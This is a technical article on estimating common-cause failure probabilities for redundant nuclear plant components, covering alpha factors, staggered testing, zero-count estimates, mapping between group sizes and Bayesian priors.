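The figure of 1 in 100,000 for the four pumps assumes that the failure data came from tests or demands that called on the whole group at once. Plants often test standby components in turn, a practice called staggered testing. Staff might test one pump each week, so each is tested every four weeks. If one fails, they test the others straight away. Degonish (2026), in *Developing a Subset of Staggered Alpha Factor Parameter Estimates*, notes that US plants must follow up within 24 hours of finding a diesel generator inoperable.

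Staggered testing gives staff more opportunities to discover a shared fault. If a fault has disabled pumps A and B, a test of either one will reveal it. A fault shared by k pumps has k chances of discovery in each round of tests, compared with one when staff test all the pumps together. Krcal and Bäckström calculate that the average probability that the group is in this failed state can be up to k times smaller if the tests are evenly spaced.

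The two standard conversion formulas are

- simultaneous testing: Q_k = kα_k Q_t / [C(m−1, k−1) Σ jα_j]
- staggered testing: Q_k = α_k Q_t / C(m−1, k−1)

For the four pumps, the staggered formula gives a probability of 0.0025 × 0.001, or 1 in 400,000, that all four fail together. This is about a quarter of what the formula for simultaneous testing gives with the same alpha factors and Q_t.

Stott and colleagues object that the alpha factors themselves depend on the testing scheme. In a round of staggered tests, each set of k components has k opportunities to reveal a joint failure, so the raw counts exaggerate the larger events compared with what a single demand on the whole group would reveal. They correct for this by dividing each count by its multiplicity:

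α_k = (n_k/k) / Σ (n_j/j).

Analysts then use these corrected alpha factors in the formula for simultaneous testing. If all the data came from staggered tests, this gives the same answer as putting the raw fractions n_k/N into the staggered formula, because the factor of k and the sum in the denominator cancel. The two approaches disagree only when analysts apply the staggered formula to fractions from simultaneous tests, and so take credit for staggered testing that was not done.

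This mistake is hard to rule out, because the US data generally do not record which kind of test revealed a failure. Stott and colleagues describe how it could distort decisions at NASA. Risk analysts on Constellation, a human spaceflight programme, could not agree on a formula, so each part of the programme chose its own. When a study compared two designs and used the staggered formula for only one, that design looked safer only because of the formula. Stott and colleagues recommend the simultaneous formula for all NASA work, even where tests are staggered. They accept that staggered tests may prevent some joint failures, for instance because different people do the tests, but neither formula includes this benefit.

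Diesel generators are one of the few cases where analysts can be fairly sure that tests are staggered. Degonish converts the recent US data on failures to start into counts for a group of two, with one joint failure and about 145 independent ones. The raw fraction α_2 is 0.0068, and dividing the joint count by two reduces it to 0.0034. Combining the data with an industry-wide prior gives estimates of 0.0087 and 0.0057. The gap narrows because Degonish uses the same prior in both cases, and this prior mixes events from different kinds of tests.

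With Degonish's failure probability of 0.00222 per generator, the simultaneous formula gives joint failure probabilities of 38 and 25 per million. The paper's printed values are half as large because its calculation leaves out the factor k = 2.

Degonish recommends that analysts always use the simultaneous formula and by default treat the published alpha factors as coming from simultaneous tests. Analysts would correct the counts only where they can show that staggered tests produced them, as with diesel generators. This default is sensible when the testing scheme is unknown, because it overstates the probability of complete failure if the tests were staggered, whereas the opposite mistake would understate it.

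The staggered formula also assumes that staff test one component at a time. Krcal and Bäckström describe a system with four components in two pairs, where staff test the components in each pair together but test the two pairs at different times. A fault in all four components then has two chances of discovery in each round instead of four, so the formula can underestimate the probability of complete failure. Some software avoids this problem by tracking the time since each component's last test. Analysts should use the simultaneous formula in these programs, because the staggered one would count the benefit of staggered testing twice.

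## What zero counts do to maximum likelihood

The simplest estimate of an alpha factor is the observed fraction n_k/N, which is also the maximum likelihood estimate. It works well when every multiplicity has occurred many times. If a multiplicity has never occurred, its estimate is zero, and so is the calculated probability of that kind of joint failure.

### Deriving the estimate

As a function of the alpha factors, the multinomial likelihood is proportional to

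α_1^(n_1) × α_2^(n_2) × … × α_m^(n_m).

The maximum likelihood estimate is the set of alpha factors that makes this product as large as possible, given that they must add up to 1. It is easier to work with the logarithm, Σ n_k ln α_k, which peaks in the same place. Moving a tiny amount of probability ε from multiplicity j to multiplicity k changes the logarithm by

ε (n_k/α_k − n_j/α_j).

At the maximum, no such move can increase the likelihood, so n_k/α_k must be the same for every multiplicity that has occurred. The alpha factors are therefore proportional to the counts, and since they add up to 1, α_k = n_k/N.

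A multiplicity with a count of zero contributes the factor α_k^0 to the likelihood, which equals 1 for any α_k. Raising α_k therefore only takes probability away from the multiplicities that did occur, which lowers the likelihood, so the maximum likelihood estimate is α_k = 0. Correcting for staggered tests does not change this estimate, because zero divided by k is zero.

### An example with 36 events

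Troffaes and colleagues use Kelly and Atwood's example of a system with four redundant components and 36 failure events. One component failed in 35 of the events, and two failed in the remaining one. There were no triple or quadruple failures. This pattern is typical. *Finding A Minimally Informative Dirichlet Prior Using Least Squares*, a conference paper from Idaho National Laboratory, describes failures of more than two or three components as especially rare.

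The maximum likelihood estimates are

- α_1 = 35/36 = 0.972
- α_2 = 1/36 = 0.028
- α_3 = 0
- α_4 = 0

With these values, a shared cause can never disable three or four components. The usual standard error of an estimated fraction, √(α_k(1 − α_k)/N), does not reveal the problem. For α_2 it is 0.027, almost as large as the estimate, which is reasonable for an estimate based on one event. For α_4 it is zero, which would mean that the estimate has no uncertainty.

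Failure rates have the same problem. Yu and colleagues give the maximum likelihood estimate of a rate as n_k/T, with a standard error of √n_k/T, and write that analysts do not consider such estimates robust when data are sparse. Their groups of four valves had one complete failure, so the standard error is as large as the estimated rate. Their groups of eight had no complete failures in 1,728 group-months, so the estimate and its standard error are both zero, even though the observation time was less than half that for the groups of four.

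### How weak the evidence is

Suppose the true value of α_4 is 0.005, so that one failure event in 200 disables all four components. The probability that 36 events include no quadruple failure is then 0.995^36, or 83 percent, so an analyst should expect to see none.

In another 15 percent of cases, the record would contain exactly one quadruple failure, and the estimate would be 1/36, more than five times too high. No record of 36 events can give an estimate close to 0.005. The estimates do average 0.005 over many such records, which helps someone adding up the risk from hundreds of similar groups, because the zeros and the overestimates roughly cancel. This is little help to an analyst assessing one plant from one record.

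An upper bound describes the evidence better than the estimate does. The 95 percent upper bound on α_4 is the value at which an empty record would have a probability of just 5 percent:

(1 − α_4)^N = 0.05.

For N = 36, the solution is 0.080, so the data do not rule out that one failure event in 13 disables the whole group.

For larger N, the bound is about 3/N, because ln(0.05) is almost exactly −3 and ln(1 − α_4) is close to −α_4 when α_4 is small. For the 36 events, this gives 0.083. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend it to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication, provided they have treated more than 30 patients.

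Analysts would need about 1,200 failure events with no quadruple failures to bring the upper bound down to 0.0025, the value from pooled US records. Motor-driven pumps at all US plants had 344 failures to start in 15 years, so they would take 52 years to produce that many events. If α_4 is 0.0025, the expected number of quadruple failures in 1,200 events is three, and the chance of seeing none is only 5 percent.

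Maximum likelihood also gives the same estimate for records of very different sizes when none of them contains a joint failure. Ma and Kvarfordt list no joint failures and five independent failures to start for turbine-driven main feedwater pumps, and no joint failures and 84 independent ones for motor-driven pumps in normally running systems. The estimate of α_2 for a group of two is zero in both cases, but the upper bound is 45 percent for the turbine-driven pumps and 3.5 percent for the motor-driven pumps.

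Maximum likelihood estimates are not much more reliable when counts are slightly above zero. US analysts give partial weight to doubtful events and convert events from groups of other sizes, so a count can be a fraction. Degonish lists three such counts of double failures for diesel generators: 1 for failing to start, 0.17 for failing to load and run, and 1.38 for failing while running. Each type also had between 145 and 178 independent failures. The maximum likelihood estimates of α_2 are 0.0068, 0.00096 and 0.0077. The eightfold difference between the last two may not mean that shared causes matter more for running than for loading. If α_2 were 0.005 for all three types, the expected count would be slightly below one in each case, and counts of 0.17 and 1.38 would not be unusual.

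### Why the error is worst for the most redundant systems

How much a wrong zero matters depends on how many components the system needs. The table uses the four pumps from the earlier example, with Q_t = 0.001, and again assumes that α_4 is really 0.005, with α_1 and α_2 slightly smaller than their estimates so that the α's still sum to 1. It compares the system failure probability calculated from the maximum likelihood estimates with the correct one, in failures per million demands.

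| Pumps the system needs | Pumps that must fail | Maximum likelihood | Correct value | Correct value divided by estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 113 | 130 | 1.15 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.21 | 19.4 | 91 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.0011 | 19.2 | 18,000 |

If the system needs three of its four pumps, double failures cause most of the risk. The record contains one double failure, so the estimate is only 13 percent too low. If one pump is enough, the system fails only when all four do. With α_3 and α_4 set to zero, this can happen only by coincidence, mostly through two separate double failures on the same demand. The calculated probability is about 1 in 930 million, but the correct value is about 1 in 52,000.

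Each redundant component added to a system makes the system's failure depend on a higher multiplicity, for which there are usually fewer data. An analyst who relies on maximum likelihood will therefore tend to overstate the benefit of the last few components more than that of the earlier ones.

Collecting more failure data on single components does not solve this. The estimate of q_t has a relative standard error of about 10 percent with 100 failures and about 1 percent with 10,000. But the conversion formula multiplies q_t by α_4, which is estimated as zero, so the estimated rate of complete failure is zero in both cases.

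More single failures do not lower the upper bound on that rate either. For a rate, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/T, where T is the observation time. Yu and colleagues' groups of eight valves had six single failures and one double failure in 1,728 group-months, so the upper bound on their rate of complete failure is 0.0017 per month, or once in 48 years. With 60 single failures in the same period, the upper bound on α_8 would have been about nine times lower and the total event rate about nine times higher, so their product would still be 3/T. Only a longer observation time or data from more groups would lower the bound.

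### Simple repairs

Analysts can replace the zero with a small positive number in several ways. The table below gives the results for the 36 events and the same four pumps, with figures from pooled US records in the last row for comparison.

| Method | α_4 | Probability that all four pumps fail |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 0 | 1 in 930 million |
| Add half an event to each multiplicity | 0.013 | 1 in 21,000 |
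| Use the 50 percent upper bound | 0.019 | 1 in 14,000 |
| Count every joint failure as complete | 0.028 | 1 in 9,800 |
| Use the 95 percent upper bound | 0.080 | 1 in 4,000 |
| Pooled US value | 0.0025 | 1 in 100,000 |

All four repairs give an α_4 at least five times the pooled value, and the largest is 32 times it. This does not prove them wrong, since a particular system may be worse than average, but the 36 events contain no evidence that this one is. The differences between the repairs come entirely from the methods.

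Cautious analysts like to use the 95 percent upper bound as the estimate, and it is a reasonable way to check whether a risk would be acceptable even in a bad case. But it is a poor basis for comparisons, because it depends on the size of the record and not on how often anything failed. Yu and colleagues' groups of eight valves, which had no complete failures, would get a rate of 0.0017 per month. That is six times the ordinary estimate of 0.00027 that their groups of four would keep, even though the groups of four had one complete failure. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that decision makers who use the rule of three may mix methods in this way and make incoherent comparisons.

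The same paper points out that the pessimism compounds when analysts combine several such estimates. Suppose an accident requires the complete failure of two separate groups, each with 36 failure events and no complete failures. Multiplying the two upper bounds on α_4 gives 0.0064. If both alpha factors were that high, the chance of seeing no complete failures in either group would be 0.25 percent, not 5 percent. A 95 percent bound on the product, calculated from both records together, is only 0.0017. Pessimism can also compound within a single group. Setting both α_3 and α_4 to 0.080 assumes that 16 percent of failure events disable three or more components, and the chance of seeing none in 36 events would then be about 0.2 percent.

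The 50 percent upper bound is less pessimistic than the 95 percent bound. It is the value at which a record of N events has an even chance of showing no complete failures, roughly 0.69/N. PTC's *Zero Failure Calculations*, part of the software company's reliability documentation, notes that people often use this bound as a point estimate and advises interpreting it carefully. Like the 95 percent bound, it depends only on the size of the record, so an analyst with 18 events and no complete failures would get almost twice the estimate of one with 36.

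Adding half an event to each multiplicity changes the counts to 35.5, 1.5, 0.5 and 0.5, for a total of 38. This has the same effect as a prior worth two imaginary events, split equally among single, double, triple and quadruple failures. The prior implies that a quarter of all failure events disable every component, which nobody who knows the equipment would expect.

This repair distorts the estimates more in larger groups. For a group of 16, it adds eight events, of which 7.5 are joint failures. With 35 observed single failures and one observed double failure, it would raise the estimated share of joint failures from 3 percent to 19 percent. An analyst can avoid this by fixing the total added and dividing it among the multiplicities, but must then justify both the total and the division.

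Merging multiplicities into broader categories can avoid zero counts. Merging triple and quadruple failures does not help here, because the combined count is still zero. Merging all joint failures gives one event in 36, but a fault tree for a system that needs only one of its four pumps still requires the share of those events that disable all four. The beta factor model treats every joint failure as complete, which sets that share to 100 percent, although the only joint failure in the record left two pumps working.

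The binomial failure rate model uses smaller joint failures to predict larger ones, but it hardly helps to fill the gap with these data. Many weak shocks could produce one double failure among 36 events, so the maximum likelihood fit attributes all 36 to weak shocks, in which each component has a probability of about 2 percent of failing. The resulting estimate of α_4 is positive, between 1 and 2 in a million, but more than a thousand times lower than the pooled US value. A separate class of rare, severe shocks could exist without appearing in so short a record.

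### The change in the US tables

Until the 2015 update, the US parameter reports included a table of maximum likelihood estimates for each category of equipment. In the 2020 update, Ma and Kvarfordt replaced these with posterior means, which they describe as more meaningful. With the 2020 data, the maximum likelihood estimate of every joint alpha factor would have been zero in nearly all of the 80 categories without a joint failure. In the remaining few, the estimates would have been undefined. For turbine-driven auxiliary feedwater pumps that fail to start, for example, n_k/N is 0/0, and every set of alpha factors fits the record equally well.

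## Turning events from other groups into usable counts

When a group has no complete failures of its own, analysts can use events from groups elsewhere. They first decide to what extent each report counts as a single, double or larger failure, because many reports describe worn components or an uncertain cause. Then, in a step called mapping, they convert the result to the size of the group they are assessing, since losing two pumps out of two is different from losing two out of four.

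### From a failure report to an impact vector

Analysts give each event in the NRC database three kinds of weight between 0 and 1. Each component gets a degradation value, which is 1 if it failed and lower if it was damaged but might still have worked. A timing factor reflects how close together the failures came, and a shared cause factor reflects how sure the analysts are that the failures had the same cause. They use these weights to calculate the impact vector, a list of how much the event counts towards each multiplicity.

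One event that Ma and colleagues list, in a group of two, counts as 1.45 single failures and 0.025 double failures. These numbers follow if one component had failed, the other had a degradation value of 0.5, the timing factor was 0.5 and the shared cause factor was 0.1:

1. The timing and shared cause factors multiply to 0.05. This is the weight for treating the failures as one common-cause event, which leaves 0.95 for treating them as unrelated.
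2. In a common-cause event, the first component failed and the second had an even chance of failing. That makes half a double failure and half a single one, or 0.025 of each after multiplying by 0.05.
3. If the failures were unrelated, the first component counts as one single failure and the second as half of one. Multiplying 1.5 by 0.95 gives 1.425.
4. The totals are 1.45 single failures and 0.025 double failures.

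The event contributes 1.45 + 2 × 0.025 = 1.5 failed components, which equals the sum of the two degradation values. The timing and shared cause factors only determine how those failures divide between single and joint events. If both factors were 1, the event would count as 0.5 double failures, 20 times the 0.025 counted here. The estimate of q_t would stay the same, but α_2 would be very different if the record contained few joint failures.

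### Likelihood without subjective weights

In another of Ma and colleagues' examples, two of three pumps have clearly failed and the third is degraded. An analyst who gives the third pump a 10 percent chance of having failed records the impact vector (0, 0.9, 0.1). The usual estimate treats these numbers as counts, so the event multiplies the likelihood by α_2^0.9 × α_3^0.1.

If the weights describe how well the report fits each possibility, the event should instead multiply the likelihood by the sum 0.9α_2 + 0.1α_3. When the record has no certain triple failure, this sum and the product from fractional counts give different maximum likelihood estimates of α_3. The product is zero at α_3 = 0, so the estimate has to be positive. The sum is still positive there, and the estimate is zero. Fractional counts can therefore replace a zero estimate with a positive one, but its value comes from the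 analyst's weight.

*Methods for Estimating Parameters of the Common Cause Failure Model* (2024) proposes dropping these weights. Analysts would record only that two or three pumps failed, which multiplies the likelihood by α_2 + α_3. The method estimates the alpha factors with two extensions of the Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution for fractions that add up to 1. The grouped Dirichlet distribution includes sums over separate sets of multiplicities, such as α_2 + α_3. The nested version includes sums over sets where one contains another, such as α_3 + α_4 within α_2 + α_3 + α_4. For some patterns of uncertainty, an algorithm fills in the unknown numbers from its current estimates, re-estimates the alpha factors, and repeats until the results settle.

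Suppose groups of three have had 90 single failures, six double failures, two triple failures and two events that were either double or triple. The likelihood is proportional to

α_1^90 × α_2^6 × α_3^2 × (α_2 + α_3)^2.

The likelihood peaks when α_2 + α_3 is 10/100, divided in the ratio 6 to 2, so α_2 is 0.075 and α_3 is 0.025. The method in effect divides the uncertain events in the same proportions as the certain ones. If all eight certain joint failures had been double, both uncertain events would count as double too, and the estimate of α_3 would be zero. The method removes a subjective choice, which is useful when there are enough certain events of each kind, but with very sparse data maximum likelihood again gives estimates of zero.

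### Mapping down to a smaller group

Suppose two of four pumps fail, and an analyst wants to use the event for a plant with only two pumps. Mapping down treats the smaller group as a random sample of the larger one. Of the six ways to choose two pumps from four, one includes both failed pumps, four include one of them, and one includes neither. The event therefore counts as 1/6 of a double failure and 2/3 of a single failure. The remaining 1/6 is not counted because neither pump in the smaller group would have failed.

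For an event with K failures in a group of M, the probability of seeing k failures in a sample of m components is

C(K, k) × C(M−K, m−k) / C(M, m).

A triple failure in a group of four counts as half a double failure and half a single failure in a group of two. A complete failure remains complete in any smaller group.

Mapping down requires no parameter beyond the group sizes, but it relies on the components being exchangeable. Suppose the four pumps are in two rooms, two in each, and a flood in one room disables both pumps there. For a plant with its only two pumps in one room, the event is evidence of a complete failure, but random sampling gives it a weight of only 1/6.

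Analysts also have to scale the number of independent failures in proportion to group size, because four pumps have twice as many single failures as two. The NRC data do not give the group size for each independent failure, so the software assumes the average size of the groups that had common-cause events, which was 5.23 for 1997 to 2015. The count of about 7,493 independent failures becomes 7,493 × 2/5.23, or 2,865, for groups of two, and 5,729 for groups of four.

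Ma and colleagues acknowledge that this is usually the wrong average, because groups that had common-cause events are not a random sample of all groups. If the correct average were 4, the independent counts would be 31 percent higher and the estimated joint alpha factors about a quarter lower.

### Mapping up to a larger group

For a larger group, analysts have to estimate what would have happened to the additional components. They distinguish between lethal and non-lethal shocks. A lethal shock disables every component, so a complete failure it causes in a group of two becomes a complete failure in a group of four. A non-lethal shock follows the binomial failure rate model, with each component's chance of failing now written ρ instead of p.

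Suppose a non-lethal shock disabled both pumps, A and B, in a group of two. With one more pump, the event would have been a complete triple failure with probability ρ. With two more pumps, C and D, there are three possibilities:

- Both also fail, with probability ρ², which makes a complete quadruple failure.
- Exactly one fails, with probability 2ρ(1−ρ), which makes a triple failure.
- Neither fails, with probability (1−ρ)², which leaves a double failure.

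The number of double failures needs a correction. A group of four has six possible pairs, but records of A and B provide evidence about only five of them. If C and D alone had failed, A and B would have kept working and the smaller group would have had nothing to report. Since all six pairs should fail equally often, the total for the other five has to be multiplied by 6/5. Single failures also contribute, because C or D might have failed along with A or B. If the group of two had n_1 single and n_2 double failures, the expected number of double failures in a group of four is

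(12/5)ρ(1−ρ)n_1 + (6/5)(1−ρ)²n_2.

NRC's published tables instead gave (5/2)ρ(1−ρ)n_1 + (1−ρ)²n_2. Ma and colleagues found this error by deriving a general formula for all group sizes. Their formula differs from ten of the 70 entries in the NRC table, which covers groups of up to six. With ρ = 0.5, the NRC formula turns one complete double failure into 0.25 double failures in a group of four, instead of the correct 0.30. All ten errors concern partial failures, so they do not change the number of complete failures that mapping produces.

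The value of ρ matters much more. With the corrected formula, one complete double failure counts as follows in a group of four:

| ρ | Double failures | Triple failures | Complete failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.03 | 0.26 | 0.72 |
| 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.2 | 0.77 | 0.32 | 0.04 |

The rows add up to slightly more than 1 because they include the events that the smaller group would have missed.

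### Choosing ρ

The NRC manual has a formula that estimates ρ separately for each event, from the elements f_k of its impact vector:

ρ = Σ k(k−1)f_k / [(m−1) Σ kf_k].

For a double failure in a group of three, this gives 0.5. For a complete failure in a group of any size, it gives 1, which treats every further component as certain to fail. NRC therefore set a maximum, which is the value used for all complete failures. The maximum was 0.85 until the 2003 update of the US estimates, which described 0.85 as very conservative and lowered the maximum to 0.5.

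Under the new maximum, a complete double failure counts as 0.25 complete failures in a group of four, down from 0.72. In a group of eight, it counts as 0.016 (0.5^6), down from 0.38 (0.85^6), a reduction by a factor of 24.

The published industry averages fell in the same pattern:

| Alpha factor | Before 2003 | 2003 update | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| α_2 in groups of two | 0.0470 | 0.0309 | 34% |
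| α_4 in groups of four | 0.0186 | 0.0037 | 80% |
| α_8 in groups of eight | 0.0091 | 0.00014 | 98% |

The 2003 update also used data from different years, so the change in ρ does not account for the whole reduction. But a lower ρ should reduce the estimates for large groups most, and those estimates did fall the most.

Analysts cannot estimate ρ from failures in groups of two. Events with one failed component mostly count as independent failures, so every remaining joint failure in these groups involves both components, whatever ρ is. Of the 56 complete failures from 1997 to 2015, 34 happened in groups of two. To map these up to larger groups, analysts need a value of ρ from another source.

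Larger groups can supply one if some of their events disabled more than two components. Ma and colleagues describe two ways to estimate ρ from such data. One is maximum likelihood, and the other sets a ratio calculated from the counts equal to its expected value:

Σ k(k−1)n_k / [(m−1) Σ kn_k] = ρ / [1 − (1−ρ)^(m−1)],

where the sums start at k = 2. Yu and colleagues' groups of four valves had two double failures, ten triple failures and one complete failure. The left side is then 76/114, or 0.67, and the solution is a ρ of about 0.63. But if no event disabled more than two components, both methods give a ρ of zero. The earlier record of 36 events, with its single double failure, would therefore never produce a complete failure by mapping up. Ma and colleagues tried out the new process on pump data but left open whether NRC should adopt it.

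The US counts for 1997 to 2015 can be used to check the maximum of 0.5 for ρ. If six components each fail with probability 0.5, 57 of the 64 equally likely outcomes have at least two failures, and one of those 57 is a complete failure. About one joint failure in 57 should therefore be complete. Groups of six or more had 98 common-cause events, for which the same calculation predicts 0.8 complete failures, but eight occurred. A smaller ρ would lower the prediction further.

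In groups of four, the error goes the other way. With ρ = 0.5, one joint failure in 11 should be complete, which predicts 5.7 complete failures among 63 events, but only two occurred. No single value of ρ fits both results. One explanation is that shocks vary widely in strength, with a few disabling nearly everything and most disabling little. Another is that analysts coded some lethal shocks as non-lethal. They coded only three events as lethal in those 19 years, all in groups of two. The coding matters because a complete double failure counts as one complete quadruple failure if the shock was lethal, but as only 0.25 of one if it was not.

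### A regression for complete failures

Mapping can produce more complete failures than the record contains. Groups of three had 12 complete failures from 1997 to 2015. Mapping would add the ten complete failures in larger groups and, with ρ = 0.5, half of the 34 in groups of two. These 27 artificial failures would be more than twice the number of real ones, and with ρ = 0.85 there would be 39.

The procedure behind the US industry averages therefore maps only the partial failures. For complete failures, analysts use regression to fit a smooth curve to the fraction of common-cause events that were complete in groups of each size. They then multiply the fitted fraction for each size by the number of events in groups of that size. Ma and colleagues think that concern about artificial failures probably led to this approach, but they found no record of the reason.

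The procedure comes from a 2010 NRC white paper, which used data from 1995 to 2005. If P is the fraction of events that are complete, the usual formula for this kind of regression is

ln(P/(1−P)) = a + bm.

Ma and colleagues could not reproduce the 2010 results with this formula in the mathematics program MATLAB, but the printed results do follow it. The left side falls by 0.49 for each additional component, and the fitted numbers of complete failures add up to 32, the number observed. Maximum likelihood requires the fitted and observed totals to match, so the original analysts probably used it to fit the curve, and Ma and colleagues probably used another method.

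For the newer data, Ma and colleagues replaced bm with b(1 − e^(−m)), which levels off in large groups. Their printed results follow P/(1−P) = a + b(1 − e^(−m)) rather than the formula they give, which uses the logarithm of P/(1−P). This would explain why their fit for environmental causes gave negative probabilities in large groups, which the formula with the logarithm cannot produce.

The fitted curve gives 10.8 complete failures in groups of four, but only two occurred. Over all group sizes it gives 62, compared with 56 observed. Fitting the original formula to the newer data by maximum likelihood gives about 13 for groups of four, which is even further from the observed two. The observed fractions of complete failures were 31 percent in groups of three, 3 percent in groups of four and 14 percent in groups of six, so no curve that falls steadily with group size can match them closely.

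A more basic problem is that the mapped counts of partial and independent failures come from groups of all sizes, but the fitted counts of complete failures come only from groups of the size in question. The estimates for complete failure therefore depend on how many events happened in groups of that size. There were 32 events in groups of eight and only three in groups of seven. By the resulting averages, a failure event is 2.6 times as likely to disable all eight components in a group of eight as all seven in a group of seven, which makes no physical sense.

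Adding the 27 artificial failures is more reasonable than it looks, because the 12 real ones come only from groups of three, while the analysis compares them with independent failures from groups of every size. Since the independent failures are pooled across group sizes, the complete failures should be too. Whether 27 is the right number to add depends on ρ.

The choice of method has a large effect on α_4 = 0.0025, the pooled value in the example with four pumps. Behind it are 14.9 quadruple failures, of which 10.8 come from the regression and 4.0 from mapped partial failures. Other treatments of the complete failures give these results:

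| Complete failures included | Total quadruple failures | α_4 | Probability that all four pumps fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two recorded in groups of four | 6.0 | 0.0010 | 1 in 250,000 |
| The 10.8 from the regression | 14.9 | 0.0025 | 1 in 100,000 |
| All 56, mapped with ρ = 0.5 | 28.5 | 0.0048 | 1 in 54,000 |

The first row is probably too low because it compares complete failures from groups of four with independent failures from all groups. The regression has the same error, but its overestimate of the number of complete failures in groups of four partly offsets it. The last row avoids this error but relies on a value of ρ that conflicts with the US record.

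### Whether scarce data justify mapping

Ma and colleagues defend mapping as a reasonable way to treat scarce data, but accept that it adds uncertainty. They point out that many experts in the United States and Europe reviewed the 1988 report that introduced it, and that NRC's studies have used mapping since. They also recommend looking for better methods and testing how much the choice of method affects the results.

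This defence works well for mapping down, because the alternative is to ignore events in larger groups and the only additional assumption is that the components are exchangeable, which the standard models already assume. For mapping up, scarcity explains why analysts need a value of ρ but does not support any particular value. Long use does not support one either, since NRC applied a maximum of 0.85 for years before deciding that it was much too high.

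An analyst assessing four pumps could use every event from groups of four or more by mapping down alone, without choosing ρ. These groups had 168 of the 268 common-cause events and ten of the 56 complete failures. To turn the events into alpha factors, the analyst would also need the number of independent failures in the same groups. The NRC data do not include this number, but it can be recorded, since the international data exchange collects it.

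For very large groups, such as those of 16, mapping down provides too few events. Data from smaller groups are therefore most needed here, but mapping them up also gives the least reliable results. One complete double failure, mapped up to a group of 16, counts as 0.10 complete failures if ρ is 0.85 and as 0.00006 if ρ is 0.5, so the estimate depends almost entirely on ρ.

Analysts can at least show how much of a result comes from mapping. When the results with and without mapping differ widely, as they do for the four pumps, a single published figure does not show the most important source of uncertainty. *Statistical Analysis of Common Cause Failure Data*, Pandey's report for the Canadian nuclear regulator, estimates failure rates for motor-operated valves with and without mapped data. It also describes a second method of mapping up, which Vaurio published in 2007.

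## Prior distributions and the weight they carry

Analysts can use events from other groups to set a prior for the alpha factors, rather than adding them directly to a group's own record. They then update the prior with the group's own events. The prior needs a mean for each alpha factor and a weight, which determines how many real events it takes to move the estimates away from those means. For a multiplicity that has never occurred, the estimate depends heavily on both the mean and the weight.

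### Updating the alpha factors

The standard prior is the Dirichlet distribution, because it has the same mathematical form as the multinomial likelihood, Π α_k^(n_k). Its density is proportional to

Π α_k^(s t_k − 1),

where the t_k are positive and add up to 1, and s is positive. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood adds the exponents, so the posterior is proportional to

Π α_k^(n_k + s t_k − 1).

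The posterior is another Dirichlet distribution, with n_k + s t_k in place of s t_k. The prior therefore acts like s imaginary events, of which s t_k have multiplicity k, and updating adds the real events to them.

To find the posterior mean, write a_k for n_k + s t_k and A for the sum of the a_k, which is N + s. The integral of Π α_k^(a_k − 1) over all possible alpha factors is Π Γ(a_k) / Γ(A). Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions and satisfies Γ(x + 1) = xΓ(x). Multiplying the density by α_k raises both a_k and A by one, which multiplies the integral by a_k/A. That ratio is the mean:

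E(α_k) = (n_k + s t_k) / (N + s).

Troffaes and colleagues also write it as a weighted average of the observed fraction and the prior mean:

E(α_k) = [N/(N + s)] × (n_k/N) + [s/(N + s)] × t_k.

With N equal to s, data and prior count equally. With N much larger than s, the estimate approaches the maximum likelihood estimate.

If multiplicity k has never occurred, the formula reduces to s t_k/(N + s), so doubling t_k doubles the estimate, however large N is. Further events without a triple or quadruple failure lower both estimates by the same factor and leave their ratio at its prior value. If an analyst initially assumes that triple failures are three times as common as quadruple ones, the ratio will still be three after a thousand single failures.

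### Why the prior matters less for the component failure rate

The component failure rate q_t has an analogous update. If a component fails M times in an observation time T, the Poisson likelihood is proportional to q_t^M e^(−q_t T). The matching prior is a gamma distribution, with a density proportional to

q_t^(uv − 1) e^(−q_t u).

It acts like uv imaginary failures in an imaginary observation time u, so its mean is v. Adding the real failures and the real time gives the posterior mean:

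E(q_t) = (M + uv) / (T + u).

The valves that Yu and colleagues studied in groups of four had 56 failures in 14,688 valve-months, or 0.00381 per month. If an analyst uses a prior equivalent to half a failure, a prior mean ten times too high raises the estimate by 0.8 percent, and one ten times too low reduces it by 7 percent. A hundredfold difference in the prior mean therefore changes the estimate by only about 9 percent. With no quadruple failures in the record, however, a hundredfold difference in t_4 would change the estimate of α_4 a hundredfold.

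For failures on demand, each demand ends in failure or success, so the prior can be a beta distribution, which is the Dirichlet distribution with two categories. A Beta(a, b) prior has mean a/(a + b) and acts like imaginary data with a failures and b successes. Under a Dirichlet prior, each alpha factor taken alone also has a beta distribution, with a = s t_k and b = s(1 − t_k).

### A prior with a fixed mean

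An analyst who wants the data to determine the estimate might look for a prior that contains no information. A common choice is Jeffreys' prior, which is uniform on the scale φ = arcsin √p. The standard error of an estimated fraction p depends on p, but on this scale it is nearly constant. In terms of p, the prior is Beta(1/2, 1/2), which is equivalent to one imaginary trial with half a failure.

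In *Constrained Noninformative Priors*, a report for the NRC, Atwood (1994) objects that this prior has a mean of one half. An analyst using it for a standby safety system would expect the system to be out of service half the time and each part to fail on half of all demands. With few data, the estimate stays close to this unrealistic mean.

Atwood's data on high-pressure coolant injection, a standby system at boiling-water reactors, show how much a prior can affect an estimate. Over seven years, the system was out of service for testing or maintenance on one of 63 demands. The last of those years had only two demands, and the system was available for both. With Jeffreys' prior, the estimated unavailability for that year is 0.5/3, or 17 percent.

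Atwood's alternative fixes the mean at a realistic value and otherwise makes the distribution as spread out as possible. On the φ scale, it is the distribution with the highest entropy, a measure of flatness, among all those with the required mean. For a fraction p, its density is proportional to

e^(bp) p^(−1/2) (1 − p)^(−1/2),

which is Jeffreys' prior multiplied by an exponential factor. The constant b sets the mean, and for a mean of 0.02 it is −25.5. Atwood calls this the constrained noninformative prior. To simplify updating, he replaces it with the beta distribution that has the same mean and variance, Beta(0.469, 22.99) in this example. With a mean of 1/63, the approximation is about Beta(0.476, 29.5). Updating it with the two demands gives an unavailability of 1.5 percent, not 17.

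For a failure rate with prior mean v, the constrained prior is exactly a gamma distribution, equivalent to observing half a failure in a time of 1/(2v). It is very wide, with a 95th percentile 3.8 times the mean and a 5th percentile about 1/250 of the mean.

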